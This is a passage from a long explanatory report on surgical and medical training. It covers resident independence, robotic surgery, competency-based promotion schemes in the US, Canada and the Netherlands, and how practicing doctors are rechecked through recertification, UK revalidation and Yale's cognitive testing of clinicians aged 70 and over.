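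The program dealt with this by giving residents their own operating room time, so they didn't hold up the attendings' lists. It also told patients about the arrangement when asking for their consent. All eight chief residents who took part said the rotation eased their move to a fellowship or independent practice. They had volunteered, and eight people are too few to show much about readiness. But the rotation shows that a hospital can give residents more independence under the present rules if it accepts slower operations.

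### Robotic surgery

New technology can also take work away from trainees. In open surgery the attending needs a second pair of hands, so a resident takes part. In robotic surgery the surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console several feet from the patient and can do nearly everything alone. By 2018, more than a third of American hospitals had at least one surgical robot (Beane 2018, *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*).

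Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 others. His *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020) describes a senior resident, Kristen, during two prostate operations six months apart. In the open operation, she leads with the attending beside her, and she closes the patient while a junior resident watches and puts in the last stitches. In the robotic one, she mostly watches. She will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours, and if she slips, the attending can take back control by tapping a screen. He knows she needs the practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes.

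A few residents became good at robotic surgery anyway, through three methods that Beane calls shadow learning (*Shadow Learning*, 2018). They specialized in robotics early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from patients before and during their rotations. And they operated near the limit of their ability, with little of the expert supervision that hospital policy required. Some did this by rotating into a department whose attendings had less experience with the robot. Those attendings were impressed by where the residents had trained and less able to see their mistakes, so they let the residents operate and sometimes asked them for advice.

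Hospitals didn't forbid or punish any of this. So close supervision in the best departments led some residents to practice where supervision was weakest, which is bad for the patients they practiced on. Beane's observations are good evidence that this happens, but he didn't measure how skilled the residents became or how their patients fared. The few who succeeded may have been unusually able or determined, in which case their methods wouldn't work as well for everyone.

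UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane's estimate that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery, which fits Kristen's 15 minutes. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* found less extreme figures. Senior trainees did 15 percent of the operation by one measure of console use and 23 percent by another, while juniors did very little. Trainees with an extra year of training did significantly more only when freeing the pulmonary artery, one of the most dangerous steps. Attendings may have waited to hand over that step until they had seen the trainee manage the easier ones, as graduated entrustment requires. Even so, attendings did most of the operation shortly before the trainees were due to do all of it.

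### How ready are graduates?

The best evidence on surgeons' readiness comes from ratings of actual operations. George, Bohnen and Williams (2017), in *Readiness of US general surgery residents for independent practice*, had attendings at 14 programs rate residents on a phone app immediately after operating with them. The attendings rated each resident's performance and, on the Zwisch scale, how much independence they had allowed. According to Reuters Health's *Are U.S. General Surgery Residents Prepared for Independent Practice?* (2017), 444 attendings rated 536 residents after 10,130 procedures.

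MDedge covered an earlier presentation of the study, which included results for residents in their last six months of training. Attendings rated 96 percent of these residents competent to do a straightforward appendectomy on their own, but only 71 percent competent to remove part of the colon. The American Board of Surgery expects graduates to be able to do both.

These ratings have the same weaknesses as other ratings by attendings, and an attending who has just spent two hours helping a resident may underestimate what the resident could have done alone. But the attending is rating a particular resident on a particular operation at which the attending was present.

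The most quoted evidence is much weaker. Mattar, Alseidi and colleagues (2013), in *General surgery residency inadequately prepares trainees for fellowship*, surveyed the directors of surgical fellowships. Ninety-one of 145 replied. Their answers included these figures:

- 21 percent for new fellows arriving unprepared for the operating room;
- 30 percent for being unable to remove a gallbladder laparoscopically without help;
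- 56 percent for being unable to suture laparoscopically;
- 66 percent for being unable to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes of a major procedure.

These numbers are easy to misread. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* takes the last one to mean that 66 percent of incoming fellows were not ready. If it is instead the share of directors who gave that opinion, some of them may have been thinking of one or two very unprepared fellows. Either way, the survey records the general impressions of fellowship directors, who have some interest in believing that residency isn't enough. But they also see graduates of many programs and have no reason to protect those programs' reputations.

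How ready surgeons say they are depends heavily on the question. Jensen, Anand and colleagues cite a survey of 1,145 graduating residents in which only 7.7 percent felt able to do all ten common operations on a list. The figure is low partly because being ready for all ten is a demanding standard. If confidence in one operation were unrelated to confidence in another, 7.7 percent would feel ready for all ten even if 77 percent felt ready for each. Residents who are confident about one operation are probably confident about others too, so the true figure for each is likely to be lower than 77 percent, though still far above 7.7.

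In an American College of Surgeons survey that Lazar and colleagues describe, 90 percent of younger surgeons said they had been prepared for practice, but senior surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues had not been. Both groups could be wrong, because new surgeons can't easily tell what they haven't learned, and senior surgeons may compare them with an overly favorable memory of themselves at that age. Nearly 60 percent of the younger surgeons had also done a fellowship, so many were describing how ready they felt after at least one more year of training.

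Critics see the popularity of fellowships as further evidence that residency is failing. *Factors influencing the decision of surgery residency graduates to pursue general surgery* (2015) reports a survey of the graduates of 2009 to 2013. In it, 74 percent had gone on to specialize, and they were less confident about common operations than those who went straight into general surgery. According to MDedge, Mattar thinks many fellows are making up for what they missed in residency. But a surgeon who wants to specialize in liver surgery has a good reason to do a fellowship however well she was trained. In the College's survey, only 20 percent of those who had done a fellowship said that feeling unprepared was part of the reason.

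### Fewer hours and less independence

Surgeons who worry about today's graduates often blame both shorter hours and closer supervision. Those who dismiss the worry say that exhausted beginners used to practice on patients, and that older doctors are nostalgic for a system that was bad for everyone. Lazar and colleagues report that some senior surgeons regard the new generation as "softer". Some emergency medicine teachers complain in *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards* that monitoring hours encourages a "clock punching" mentality.

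Shorter hours and closer supervision are separate changes, and a program could reverse either without the other. A resident working 100 hours a week may only hold retractors, while one working 60 may operate with an attending who watches without stepping in. iCOMPARE changed residents' hours but not their supervision, so it can't show how closer supervision affects learning. It also didn't follow the residents into practice.

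Hours may still affect independence indirectly. An attending who sees a resident for a few short shifts has less chance to develop grounded trust, and a resident who goes home when her shift ends doesn't find out whether her plan for a patient worked. Programs could address this without lengthening the work week by keeping residents with the same attendings for longer, which Al-Sulaiman and colleagues recommend for family medicine. The protocol for iCOMPARE, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, notes that limits in Europe and New Zealand are much lower than 80 hours.

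The defenders of the present system are right that the evidence doesn't establish a decline in readiness. There are no comparable ratings of residents from 1985, so the ratings by George and colleagues can't show whether earlier graduates were just as unready for a colectomy. Some of those graduates may have learned it on their first patients in practice, with no attending to rate them. But the defenders can't claim too much for the reforms, either. Lazar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of surgical studies that found no definite improvement in patient safety after the limits on hours, and trials of extra supervision at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Pennsylvania found no clear benefit.

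The critics' best evidence is a 2024 study of cancer operations by Underwood and colleagues, which Lazar and colleagues cite. In some kinds of operation, attendings rated fewer than half of senior residents and fellows ready for practice. But even trainees they rated ready or better got the lowest level of supervision in less than a quarter of cases. Some of that supervision surely protected patients, since cancer surgery is difficult and a trainee who did well last time may struggle with the next tumor. But if attendings seldom step back even from trainees they consider ready, neither longer hours nor better ratings will give those trainees much practice at working alone.

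## Can promotion depend on competence instead of time?

A surgical resident who has mastered everything on the board's list by the end of her fourth year still has to do a fifth, and a classmate who hasn't mastered it by the end of the fifth year will probably graduate anyway. If competence is the standard, residents should finish when they reach it, some early and some late. Danielle Pigneri, a trauma surgeon writing for Doximity, a network for doctors, thinks this might help struggling residents most, because someone who needs another three to six months would no longer have to repeat a whole year.

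Fixed training terms don't make every resident ready. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* followed 1,987 pediatric residents. By graduation, at least 90 percent of them had reached the level of unsupervised practice for only 8 of the 17 pediatric EPAs. Some ratings may have been too harsh, but the programs graduated residents they had themselves rated as unready for part of the job.

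### Why the years are fixed

Hospitals depend on residents to staff their wards. If three of ten senior residents finish in January, somebody has to cover their night shifts until July. If one stays six months longer, she needs a salary, and she does operations that the next class was supposed to do. Once she passes the standard length of training, Medicare generally counts her as half a resident when it calculates its direct payments to the hospital. Most fellowships start in the summer, so a resident who finishes in February may have to wait months to begin one.

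Specialty boards also require a minimum time in training, and most states require one for a full license. A foreign doctor on a training visa may lose the right to stay in the country when her training ends. *“Promotion in Place” could be the biggest change to GME in years*, from the American Medical Association, reports that programs that liked the idea of varying the length of training still hesitated over the extra work and salaries.

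Committees would also have to work differently. *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education* (Goldhamer, Martinez-Lage and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with program directors at 34 California residencies, where most committees focused on struggling residents. That works if all the other residents finish on the same day. But to let a resident finish early, a committee has to show that she is ready, and Goldhamer and colleagues found that explicit criteria for this were often missing. *Use of graded responsibility and common entrustment considerations* reports that emergency medicine programs still assign most responsibilities by year of training.

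### Programs that varied the time

Orthopedic surgeons at the University of Toronto started a competency-based stream in July 2009, alongside their ordinary five-year residency. They divided the curriculum into 21 modules, taught surgical skills intensively at the start, and watched residents at work much more often. Residents moved on when they met the goals. Frank, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 176*, reports that most graduates finished in four years, that all passed their exams, and that some learners needed extra time to reach the standard. Markku Nousiainen and colleagues are more cautious in *Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (2018), writing that shortening training was not their goal and that it happened for "some learners".

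Toronto changed how it taught residents as well as when they could finish, so the new teaching may have helped them learn faster. It also took much more of the faculty's time, and the cost of the simulation and teaching labs rose about fifteenfold before falling by half. The hospital may therefore not have saved any money, even when residents finished a year early. The program had no data on how its graduates' patients fared. Toronto moved all its orthopedic residents to the new curriculum in 2013–14, according to the university's *Competency-Based Medical Education*, but its *Graduates of the Division of Orthopaedic Surgery* now lists the residency as five years long.

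Education in Pediatrics Across the Continuum (EPAC) let American trainees move from medical school to residency, and then to practice or a fellowship, once a committee judged them ready. *Competency-based advancement in medical education* (O'Connor, Hobday and colleagues, 2026) followed 56 learners at four universities from 2013 to 2023. Forty-four completed the program as designed. Students needed between 14.5 and 26 four-week blocks to become ready for residency, a difference of almost a year.

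In residency the differences nearly vanished, with residents taking about 35 months on average instead of the usual 36, and a range of about 29 to 37. Most people may need about three years to become a pediatrician, but a committee that knows when a resident's fellowship starts may also tend to judge her ready by that date. *Learner Levels of Supervision Across the Continuum of Pediatrics Training* (Schwartz, Borman-Shoap and colleagues, 2021) found that supervision was "tightly bound to the training setting" even with a seamless curriculum, which suggests that institutions' habits matter as well as ability.

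O'Connor and colleagues report that 93 percent of EPAC participants passed the pediatric board's exam on the first attempt (95 percent confidence interval 81 to 98), and that their milestone ratings were similar to those of other graduates at the same sites. The program had only 44 people, so the study could have missed a sizable difference. Those who completed the program may also have been unusually able or committed.

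Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston got around the staffing problem with "promotion in place", in which a resident who is ready ahead of schedule graduates and stays on as a junior attending. She needs no supervisor, but she works among people who know her, in areas where she has already rotated. The model's designers call this "sheltered independence". John Patrick Co, who directs residency training for the hospital's parent system, told the American Medical Association that "the goal here is not to graduate people early" but to be surer that they are ready (*Residency pilot aims help faster learners become attendings*).

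The hospital's pathology residency launched the scheme in 2020–21. To qualify, a resident needed milestone ratings of at least level 3, a score at or above the 30th percentile on the annual training exam, and the agreement of the competency committee. The required milestone rating was below the usual target for graduation, although the program applied it about six months before a resident could be promoted. According to *Implementing the Promotion in Place Model of Competency-Based Time-Variable Graduate Medical Education*, 24 of 30 residents qualified in the first four years and 17 accepted. Four of the 17 took a leave of absence and graduated on the usual date, and licensing delays or visa requirements stopped two more. The other 11 worked as junior attendings for 5 to 24 weeks, with a median of 9.

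All the residents passed their board exams at the first attempt, and nobody filed a patient safety report about any of them. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems:

- In the first two years, credentialing was late, so the early graduates still worked under oversight.
- Eight of the 11 started a fellowship early and became junior attendings after finishing it, which means they had more training than an ordinary new graduate.
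- With no reports about 11 doctors, the true share who would attract one could still be almost a quarter.

The program also didn't need to extend anyone's training, so it tested only early promotion.

The Netherlands has gone furthest in making variable time national policy. Its pediatric program has used nine EPAs in all seven training regions since 2017, with about 300 residents enrolled at any time, according to *Residents’ Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*. Hall, Oswald and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Competence by Design as a Large System Change Initiative* that other Dutch specialties had followed by 2019 and that training became shorter overall, but they don't say by how much. Part of the time saved may be time residents had already worked in hospital posts before training.

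### How many promotions would be wrong?

Suppose 100 residents reach the end of training and 90 of them are ready. The program uses an assessment that passes 80 percent of ready residents and 20 percent of unready ones. It promotes 72 who are ready and 2 who are not. It holds back 8 unready residents, but also 18 who are ready, so more than two-thirds of the people it holds back don't need more training.

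The program could make the assessment stricter, so that only 10 percent of unready residents pass. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 66 percent of ready residents will then pass. Or it could keep the old bar, assess everyone three times, and promote those who pass at least twice. If the errors are independent, a ready resident passes with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

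and an unready one with a probability of 0.104. These are the results, rounded to whole residents:

| Rule | Ready, promoted | Unready, promoted | Ready, held back | Unready, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone graduates on the usual date | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One assessment | 72 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| One stricter assessment | 59 | 1 | 31 | 9 |
| Two passes out of three | 81 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The stricter bar and the extra assessments each let one unready resident through, but the stricter bar holds back 31 ready residents, compared with 9 for the extra assessments. Extra assessments are therefore the better remedy if a program can get them and they are independent.

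A pass on the same assessment is less reliable when residents take it early, because fewer of them are ready. Suppose only 50 of the 100 residents are ready a year before the usual date. If all 100 took the assessment once, 40 ready residents and 10 unready ones would pass, so one promotion in five would be a mistake, compared with one in 37 at the usual date. Letting residents repeat the assessment until they pass is also risky, because an unready resident who learns nothing between attempts has nearly an even chance of passing at least one of three.

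If the Boston committee overlooks a resident who is ready, she still graduates on the usual date. In a program with no usual date, she would have to stay until the committee changed its mind.

### Canada's Competence by Design

Canada has tried to collect far more observations in every specialty except family medicine. Its four-stage scheme, Competence by Design, covers 67 specialties and subspecialties in more than 1,000 programs, according to *Competency-Based Medical Education at Scale*. Previously, a single supervisor typically filled in one form at the end of each four-week block. Now supervisors rate and comment on EPAs as residents perform them, and the program's competence committee works from the collected record. In one specialty's first year, recorded assessments rose from fewer than 20 per resident to between 90 and 230, according to a study cited by Frank, Karpinski and colleagues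 (2024) in *Competence By Design*.

Residents can graduate early under Competence by Design, but the vast majority finish at the usual time. Committees are more likely to change a resident's rotations than her graduation date. The scheme has therefore tested frequent assessment on a very large scale, but variable training time on only a small one.

Program directors are fairly positive. Hall and colleagues report that 70 percent of those who responded to the Royal College's 2022 survey said implementation was going well. Directors described more coaching and better-justified decisions about promotion. But some programs had only added the new forms to their old system, and residents were chasing reluctant supervisors for ratings and treating EPAs as boxes to tick. The directors were also judging a scheme they were responsible for running.

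Residents' accounts are harsher. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites a 2020 report by Quebec's residents' federation, in which 67 percent said the scheme's paperwork frustrated them at least once a week and 42 percent reported burnout. Residents at Dalhousie University spent about two hours a week tracking their EPAs and called the scheme a "crushing burden". Burnout is common among residents everywhere, so we can't tell from the Quebec figure how much the scheme added. *Exploring residents' perceptions of competency-based medical education across Canada* (Braund, Patel and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison because its 2018 survey covered 105 residents in competency-based programs and 270 in traditional ones. Those in competency-based programs reported more stress, anxiety and frustration. Some residents also chose clinical work because it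 would complete EPAs.

Additional observations are less useful when they come from easy cases and generous supervisors. Those ratings are all biased upward, so the committee may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

As the scheme approached its sixth year, the Royal College's *Commitment to action statement on enhanced flexibility for CBD program implementation* acknowledged "several unintended negative impacts", including the burden of EPA observations and the effect on residents' and teachers' well-being. After 18 months of consultation, the college's council approved the *CBD Adaptations Plan* in June 2024. Universities may now vary the scheme locally. Committees must still assess every resident on every EPA, but the national observation numbers are only guidelines, and the college doesn't audit them when it accredits programs. By July 2024, 88 percent of the 67 disciplines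 had adopted the scheme, and the college expected the rest to do so by 2026.

These changes should reduce the paperwork. They also leave each committee to decide how much evidence is enough, and a committee short of time could settle for too little. The college does rule out going back to promoting residents solely on periodic summary reports.

### What would show that early promotion is safe?

The residents a program promotes early are usually its best, so comparing them with their classmates would make early promotion look safe even if it weren't. A better study would have a committee identify everyone who is ready early, then randomly assign half to graduate and half to finish the usual term. Researchers would then compare how the two groups' patients fare during the doctors' first year or two of unsupervised work.

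If 5 percent of patients normally have a serious complication, a study would need about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent. At 200 operations per surgeon, each group would need at least 40 new surgeons, and more in practice because results from the same surgeon tend to be similar. No single residency could run a study this large, but a specialty board could.

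Researchers would have to test later promotion differently, by finding out whether residents who stay longer catch up or whether some just repeat the same mistakes for another six months.

No program described here has published evidence of either kind. When Hall and colleagues wrote in early 2023, the Royal College had completed no outcome studies, although the scheme had been running for more than five years. Fixed terms have never passed such a test either. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to make every resident serve exactly five years, though it does support introducing early promotion where experienced colleagues are nearby and someone is counting complications.

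American surgeons are preparing to pilot promotion based on competence. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Promotion in Place Pilot FAQ* (2026), a resident would need to be practice-ready on all but the most rarely assessed EPAs, pass the written board exam, and meet the usual minimum number of operations. She would then work for six months as an attending at the hospital that trained her. The American Board of Surgery has agreed in principle to waive its time requirement, but would certify her only if she stayed for the full six months.

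The pilot's planners intend to collect data on patient safety. They should also track how these surgeons perform at their next hospitals, since Huckman and Pisano's study suggests that good results at one hospital may not carry over to another.

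## Who checks doctors once they work alone?

A surgeon who finishes residency at 33 may operate until she is 70. During her residency, a committee reviewed her work at least twice a year. Afterwards, no committee regularly asks how much supervision she needs, on the assumption that she needs none. Ten Cate and Taylor want a trainee's permission for an activity to lapse if she stops practicing it, but a qualified doctor usually keeps hers until somebody takes it away.

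### The checks that remain

The hospital is best placed to notice if a doctor's work gets worse. Most hospitals require all their medical staff to apply for reappointment every few years, according to Undark's *Screening Older Doctors* (2020). In the late 2000s, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, introduced two kinds of review. Focused professional practice evaluation is for doctors who are new to the hospital, want privileges for another procedure, or have worried colleagues. For a limited period, someone watches the doctor's cases or reads her charts, much as an attending would with a resident. Ongoing professional practice evaluation covers every doctor. Each department collects figures such as complications and readmissions and uses them to compare its doctors.

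These figures are often too small to show much. Suppose a surgeon does 100 operations a year and her complication rate has doubled from 5 to 10 percent. If her department investigates anyone with ten or more complications in a year, it has only a 55 percent chance of investigating her that year. It will also investigate about 3 percent of the surgeons whose rate is still 5 percent. Her colleagues review the figures, and they may need her to cover their weekends, so they have at least as much reason to overlook a problem as an attending who passes a weak resident. A doctor who works only in her own office may have no hospital privileges for anyone to review.

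State medical boards renew licenses every few years without another exam, typically requiring a fee and some hours of continuing education. Otherwise they mostly respond to complaints. Many mistakes never lead to a malpractice claim, because the patient must be harmed, suspect a mistake and find a lawyer. Some claims also follow good care that turned out badly. Hospitals must check a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions when they appoint a doctor and every two years after that, but a doctor appears in it only after something has gone wrong. Maintenance of certification, the periodic requirements a specialist must meet to stay board certified, is the main check that tests doctors before anyone has complained.

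### Do doctors get worse with age?

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only one found that more experienced doctors did better on every outcome.

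The evidence was most consistent for knowledge, with younger doctors doing better in all 12 studies. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments save lives after a heart attack, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had disproved, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. An older doctor may have learned to use lidocaine this way during residency, when it was good practice, and no attending has corrected her since.

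Only seven studies measured what happened to patients. In the strongest, which covered 39,007 people with heart attacks, mortality was 0.5 percent higher for each year since the doctor had left medical school. But the standard error was 0.27 percent, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* reviewed 52 studies published between 2004 and 2020 and found no clear link between experience and overall quality. It did find that more experienced doctors were safer, particularly in surgery.

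Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied 736,537 hospital admissions of Medicare patients treated by 18,854 hospitalists. They compared doctors within the same hospital, which is a fairer comparison because hospitalists work in shifts and patients mostly get whichever doctor is on duty. After adjustment, 10.8 percent of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, 11.1 percent if the doctor was in their forties, 11.3 percent in their fifties, and 12.1 percent at 60 or over. If age caused the whole difference, moving 77 patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest would prevent one death.

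The pattern depended on how many patients a doctor treated. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each additional ten years of the doctor's age was associated with 19 percent higher odds that a patient would die. Among those with more than about 200, the increase was 1 percent, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Treating many patients may keep a doctor's skills fresh. But some doctors may also treat fewer patients because their skills are fading, whether they decide to cut back themselves or colleagues encourage them to.

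The older doctors may not have declined. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of them probably began in primary care and moved to hospitals later, while their younger colleagues trained for hospital work from the start. Tsugawa and colleagues compared different doctors at the same time, so they couldn't tell whether the older doctors had been better at 40 or whether the younger ones would be worse at 65.

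For surgeons, it is unclear even whether older age is associated with better or worse patient outcomes. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* pooled several studies and found mortality 14 percent higher among patients of old surgeons than among those of middle-aged ones, with no clear difference in major complications. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 14 studies of surgeons and found that patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality. The age at which the studies counted a surgeon as old ranged from 45 to 65. Age is therefore a poor substitute for looking at a particular doctor's work.

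### Does recertification improve care?

American specialists used to get board certificates for life. In 1990 ABIM, the internal medicine board, began to issue certificates that expired after ten years, but let existing holders keep theirs permanently. Researchers could then compare two groups of internists who were nearly the same age, only one of which had to recertify.

In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), Bradley Gray of the American Board of Internal Medicine and his colleagues compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who were exempt. They followed Medicare patients of both groups and counted hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented, such as those caused by badly controlled diabetes.

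| | Had to recertify | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable stays per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable stays per 1,000 patients a year, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Annual cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Annual cost per patient, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Hospital stays rose in both groups, probably because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the requirement made a difference of 0.1 stays per 1,000 patients (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). Costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to recertify, a difference of about 2.5 percent of the average cost.

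*Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) reports that the researchers said their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general, but the interval rules out a change of much more than 3 percent in preventable stays. The researchers could have missed a larger benefit only if it began before 2001. The 1991 group had known for ten years that an exam was coming, and some may already have been studying for it during the comparison period.

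Gray explains the lower costs by saying that studying for the exam taught internists to order fewer pointless tests and referrals. This is plausible, but the study didn't show that the exam had this effect on ordering. He told MDedge's *Studies* that the savings probably far exceeded the cost of the program. Several of Gray's coauthors also worked for ABIM, and another received royalties related to assessing clinical competence. These ties are a reason to be more cautious about the savings than about the finding on hospital stays, because only the savings favor the program.

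In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (2014), Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, who had no such ties, compared 71 internists whose certificates were time-limited with 34 whose certificates weren't. All the internists provided primary care at one of four VA medical centers. The study found no significant difference between the groups on ten measures, such as screening for bowel cancer and controlling blood pressure.

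The study by Hayes and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of recertification on the quality of care, although Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist who leads a rival certifier, wrote that it "completely and simply supports" his view that there is none. The odds that a patient took a beta-blocker after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 43 percent lower to 90 percent higher with a doctor who had to recertify than with one who was exempt. The exempt doctors had also all certified before 1990 and the others mostly later, so the study can't separate the effect of recertification from that of age as well as Gray's did.

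Later research has mostly compared doctors who keep up their certification with doctors who let it lapse. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* looked at 1,260 internists 20 years after they certified in 1991, and those who had kept up their certification did somewhat better on routine measures of care. But doctors who choose to recertify may also be more likely to remember routine care, such as ordering a diabetic patient's blood test. That makes this comparison weaker than the one in 2014, when the year of certification decided who had to recertify.

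*Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019) covered 1,301 internists who took the recertification exam. Well-organized practices gave better care only if the doctor had scored well on the exam. This suggests that the exam measures something useful, as the first certification exam also seems to. But a test can identify doctors who know less without making them learn more. If a program lets nearly everyone pass eventually, it will benefit patients mainly through what doctors learn while preparing.

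### The internists' revolt

In 2014 ABIM expanded its program to require an assessment every two years as well as an exam every ten, and internists went into "open revolt", according to *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017). The fees annoyed them, but the time required was a bigger burden. Many also thought the content was irrelevant. For example, a doctor who had treated only hospital patients for 15 years could spend her weekends studying outpatient care that she would never provide.

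ABIM apologized in early 2015 and suspended some of the new requirements. By then, Teirstein and other critics had founded the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), which recertifies licensed doctors who once passed a conventional board's exam and have completed enough continuing education. Some critics did not oppose recertification in principle. A comment in NBPAS's *MOC Journal Club* (2018) concedes that the concept makes intuitive sense but says its design, execution and evidence have lagged behind.

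ABMS, the umbrella body for the conventional boards, set up a commission on the future of the program. In 2019 the commission recommended replacing the occasional high-stakes exam with frequent assessments that also help doctors learn. Most boards now offer assessments like these. Since 2022, for example, internists have been able to answer 30 questions every three months, looking things up if they like, instead of taking an exam every ten years.

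With continuing questions, a doctor finds out within minutes that a treatment she uses is out of date, instead of up to ten years later. She can also look up answers, as she would for a patient. But like the old exam, the questions can't show whether a surgeon's hands have begun to shake or a doctor no longer listens to patients. The 2014 studies examined the old program, so they can't settle whether the new one improves care.

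More than a million American doctors hold a certificate from one of the conventional boards, according to ABMS (2026), but these boards are losing their exclusive position. In August 2026 the Florida Board of Medicine allowed doctors certified by NBPAS to advertise themselves as specialists. The *American Board of Medical Specialties Statement* (2026) objects that Florida exempted NBPAS from a rule that certifiers must give their own initial exam. ABMS has an interest in keeping out a competitor, but it is right that NBPAS relies on other boards' exams. The decision covers only advertising, so hospitals and insurers can still insist on a conventional certificate.

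### Revalidation in Britain

The United Kingdom checks doctors through their employers. Since December 2012, every doctor with a license to practice has had to revalidate, normally every five years. At a yearly appraisal, she and another doctor discuss her training, complaints, serious incidents and efforts to improve her work. At least once in the five years, she must also collect feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor called a responsible officer, often the hospital's medical director, then recommends that the General Medical Council renew her license or postpone the decision, or reports that she hasn't taken part.

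Because British revalidation has no exam, it gives less protection against outdated knowledge than American recertification does, but it covers things an exam leaves out, such as how a doctor treats nurses. It also reaches doctors whom an American board can't, because a British doctor who refuses to take part can lose her license, while certification in the United States is legally voluntary. But an appraisal depends heavily on what the doctor brings to it, and she can present her best work, just as a resident can choose which visits an attending sees. Her appraiser also has to both coach and judge her.

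British doctors referred for a regulatory hearing had a mean age of 47, compared with 42 for all registered doctors, according to *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication*. Older doctors did not receive systematically harsher decisions once the researchers accounted for whether the doctors attended the hearing and had a lawyer.

### Testing doctors at 70

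More than 15 percent of practicing American physicians are over 65, according to *Physicians and Cognitive Decline*. On average, people's cognitive ability falls by more than 20 percent between 40 and 75, but the AAMC cites a review noting that some older physicians keep their abilities while others are profoundly impaired. Airline pilots must retire at 65 regardless of ability, but surgeons have no such limit.

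In 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut adopted a policy requiring practitioners aged 70 or over to take eye and neuropsychological tests when they apply for privileges and every two years afterwards. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reports on the first 141 people tested, most of them physicians. Eighty-one had normal results and could wait two years for the next test, according to HealthLeaders. Thirty-four had slightly weak results and had to return after one year. Eighteen, or 12.7 percent, had deficits likely to prevent them from practicing safely on their own. Six retired, and the other 12 agreed to work under close supervision.

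The hospital reversed graduated entrustment for those 12 doctors, moving them from unsupervised practice back to a level of supervision they had left decades earlier. Hospitals rarely do this, although it is an obvious alternative to letting a failing doctor carry on or ending her career.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70* quotes Cooney as saying that nobody had previously raised concerns about any of the 18 with the hospital authorities. Reappointment, peer review and complaints may all have missed 18 impaired clinicians, or the tests may have picked out people who still did their jobs well, since experience and good colleagues can make up for a slower memory. We would need to know how the 18 clinicians' patients fared to tell which explanation is right. The clinicians' acceptance of the restrictions isn't strong evidence either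 way, because their privileges were at stake.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the hospital on February 11, 2020. *Court Ruling in Yale Hospital's Late Career Practitioner Policy* (Gay, 2020) explains that the suit alleges discrimination based on both age and disability. In 2022 the EEOC told the court that Yale had admitted it had no evidence that the policy made patients safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). Such evidence would be hard to get from 141 people. But the hospital could have looked for warning signs, for example by having reviewers who didn't know the test results compare the charts of clinicians who passed with those of clinicians who failed.

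On October 23, 2026, the judge refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. Duane Morris' *Not On The Papers* (2026) summarizes the arguments. Yale says that age is the best single indicator of cognitive decline and that its tests are well accepted. The EEOC's expert says such tests often fail to predict how people behave in real life. The EEOC also objects that the policy covers practitioners who only teach, and that Yale already had other ways to measure competence and an "exemplary safety record". A hospital's overall results can stay excellent while one doctor in a hundred gets worse, so the safety record supports the EEOC's case less than it seems to.

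The lawsuit has discouraged other hospitals. Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, ran a similar program for $50,000 to $60,000 a year and got similar results. Rocco Orlando, who hoped the program would spread nationwide, told KFF Health News that he had seen "zero progress" in recent years.

A hospital could avoid singling out older doctors by testing everyone at reappointment. But very few 45-year-olds have dementia, so most who failed at that age would probably be healthy doctors having a bad day. It would be more useful to have a colleague watch every doctor at work for a day or two before each reappointment. This would also identify doctors with good test scores but careless habits, though they would presumably be more careful while being watched.

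## What happened when surgeons took up an operation their teachers had never done?

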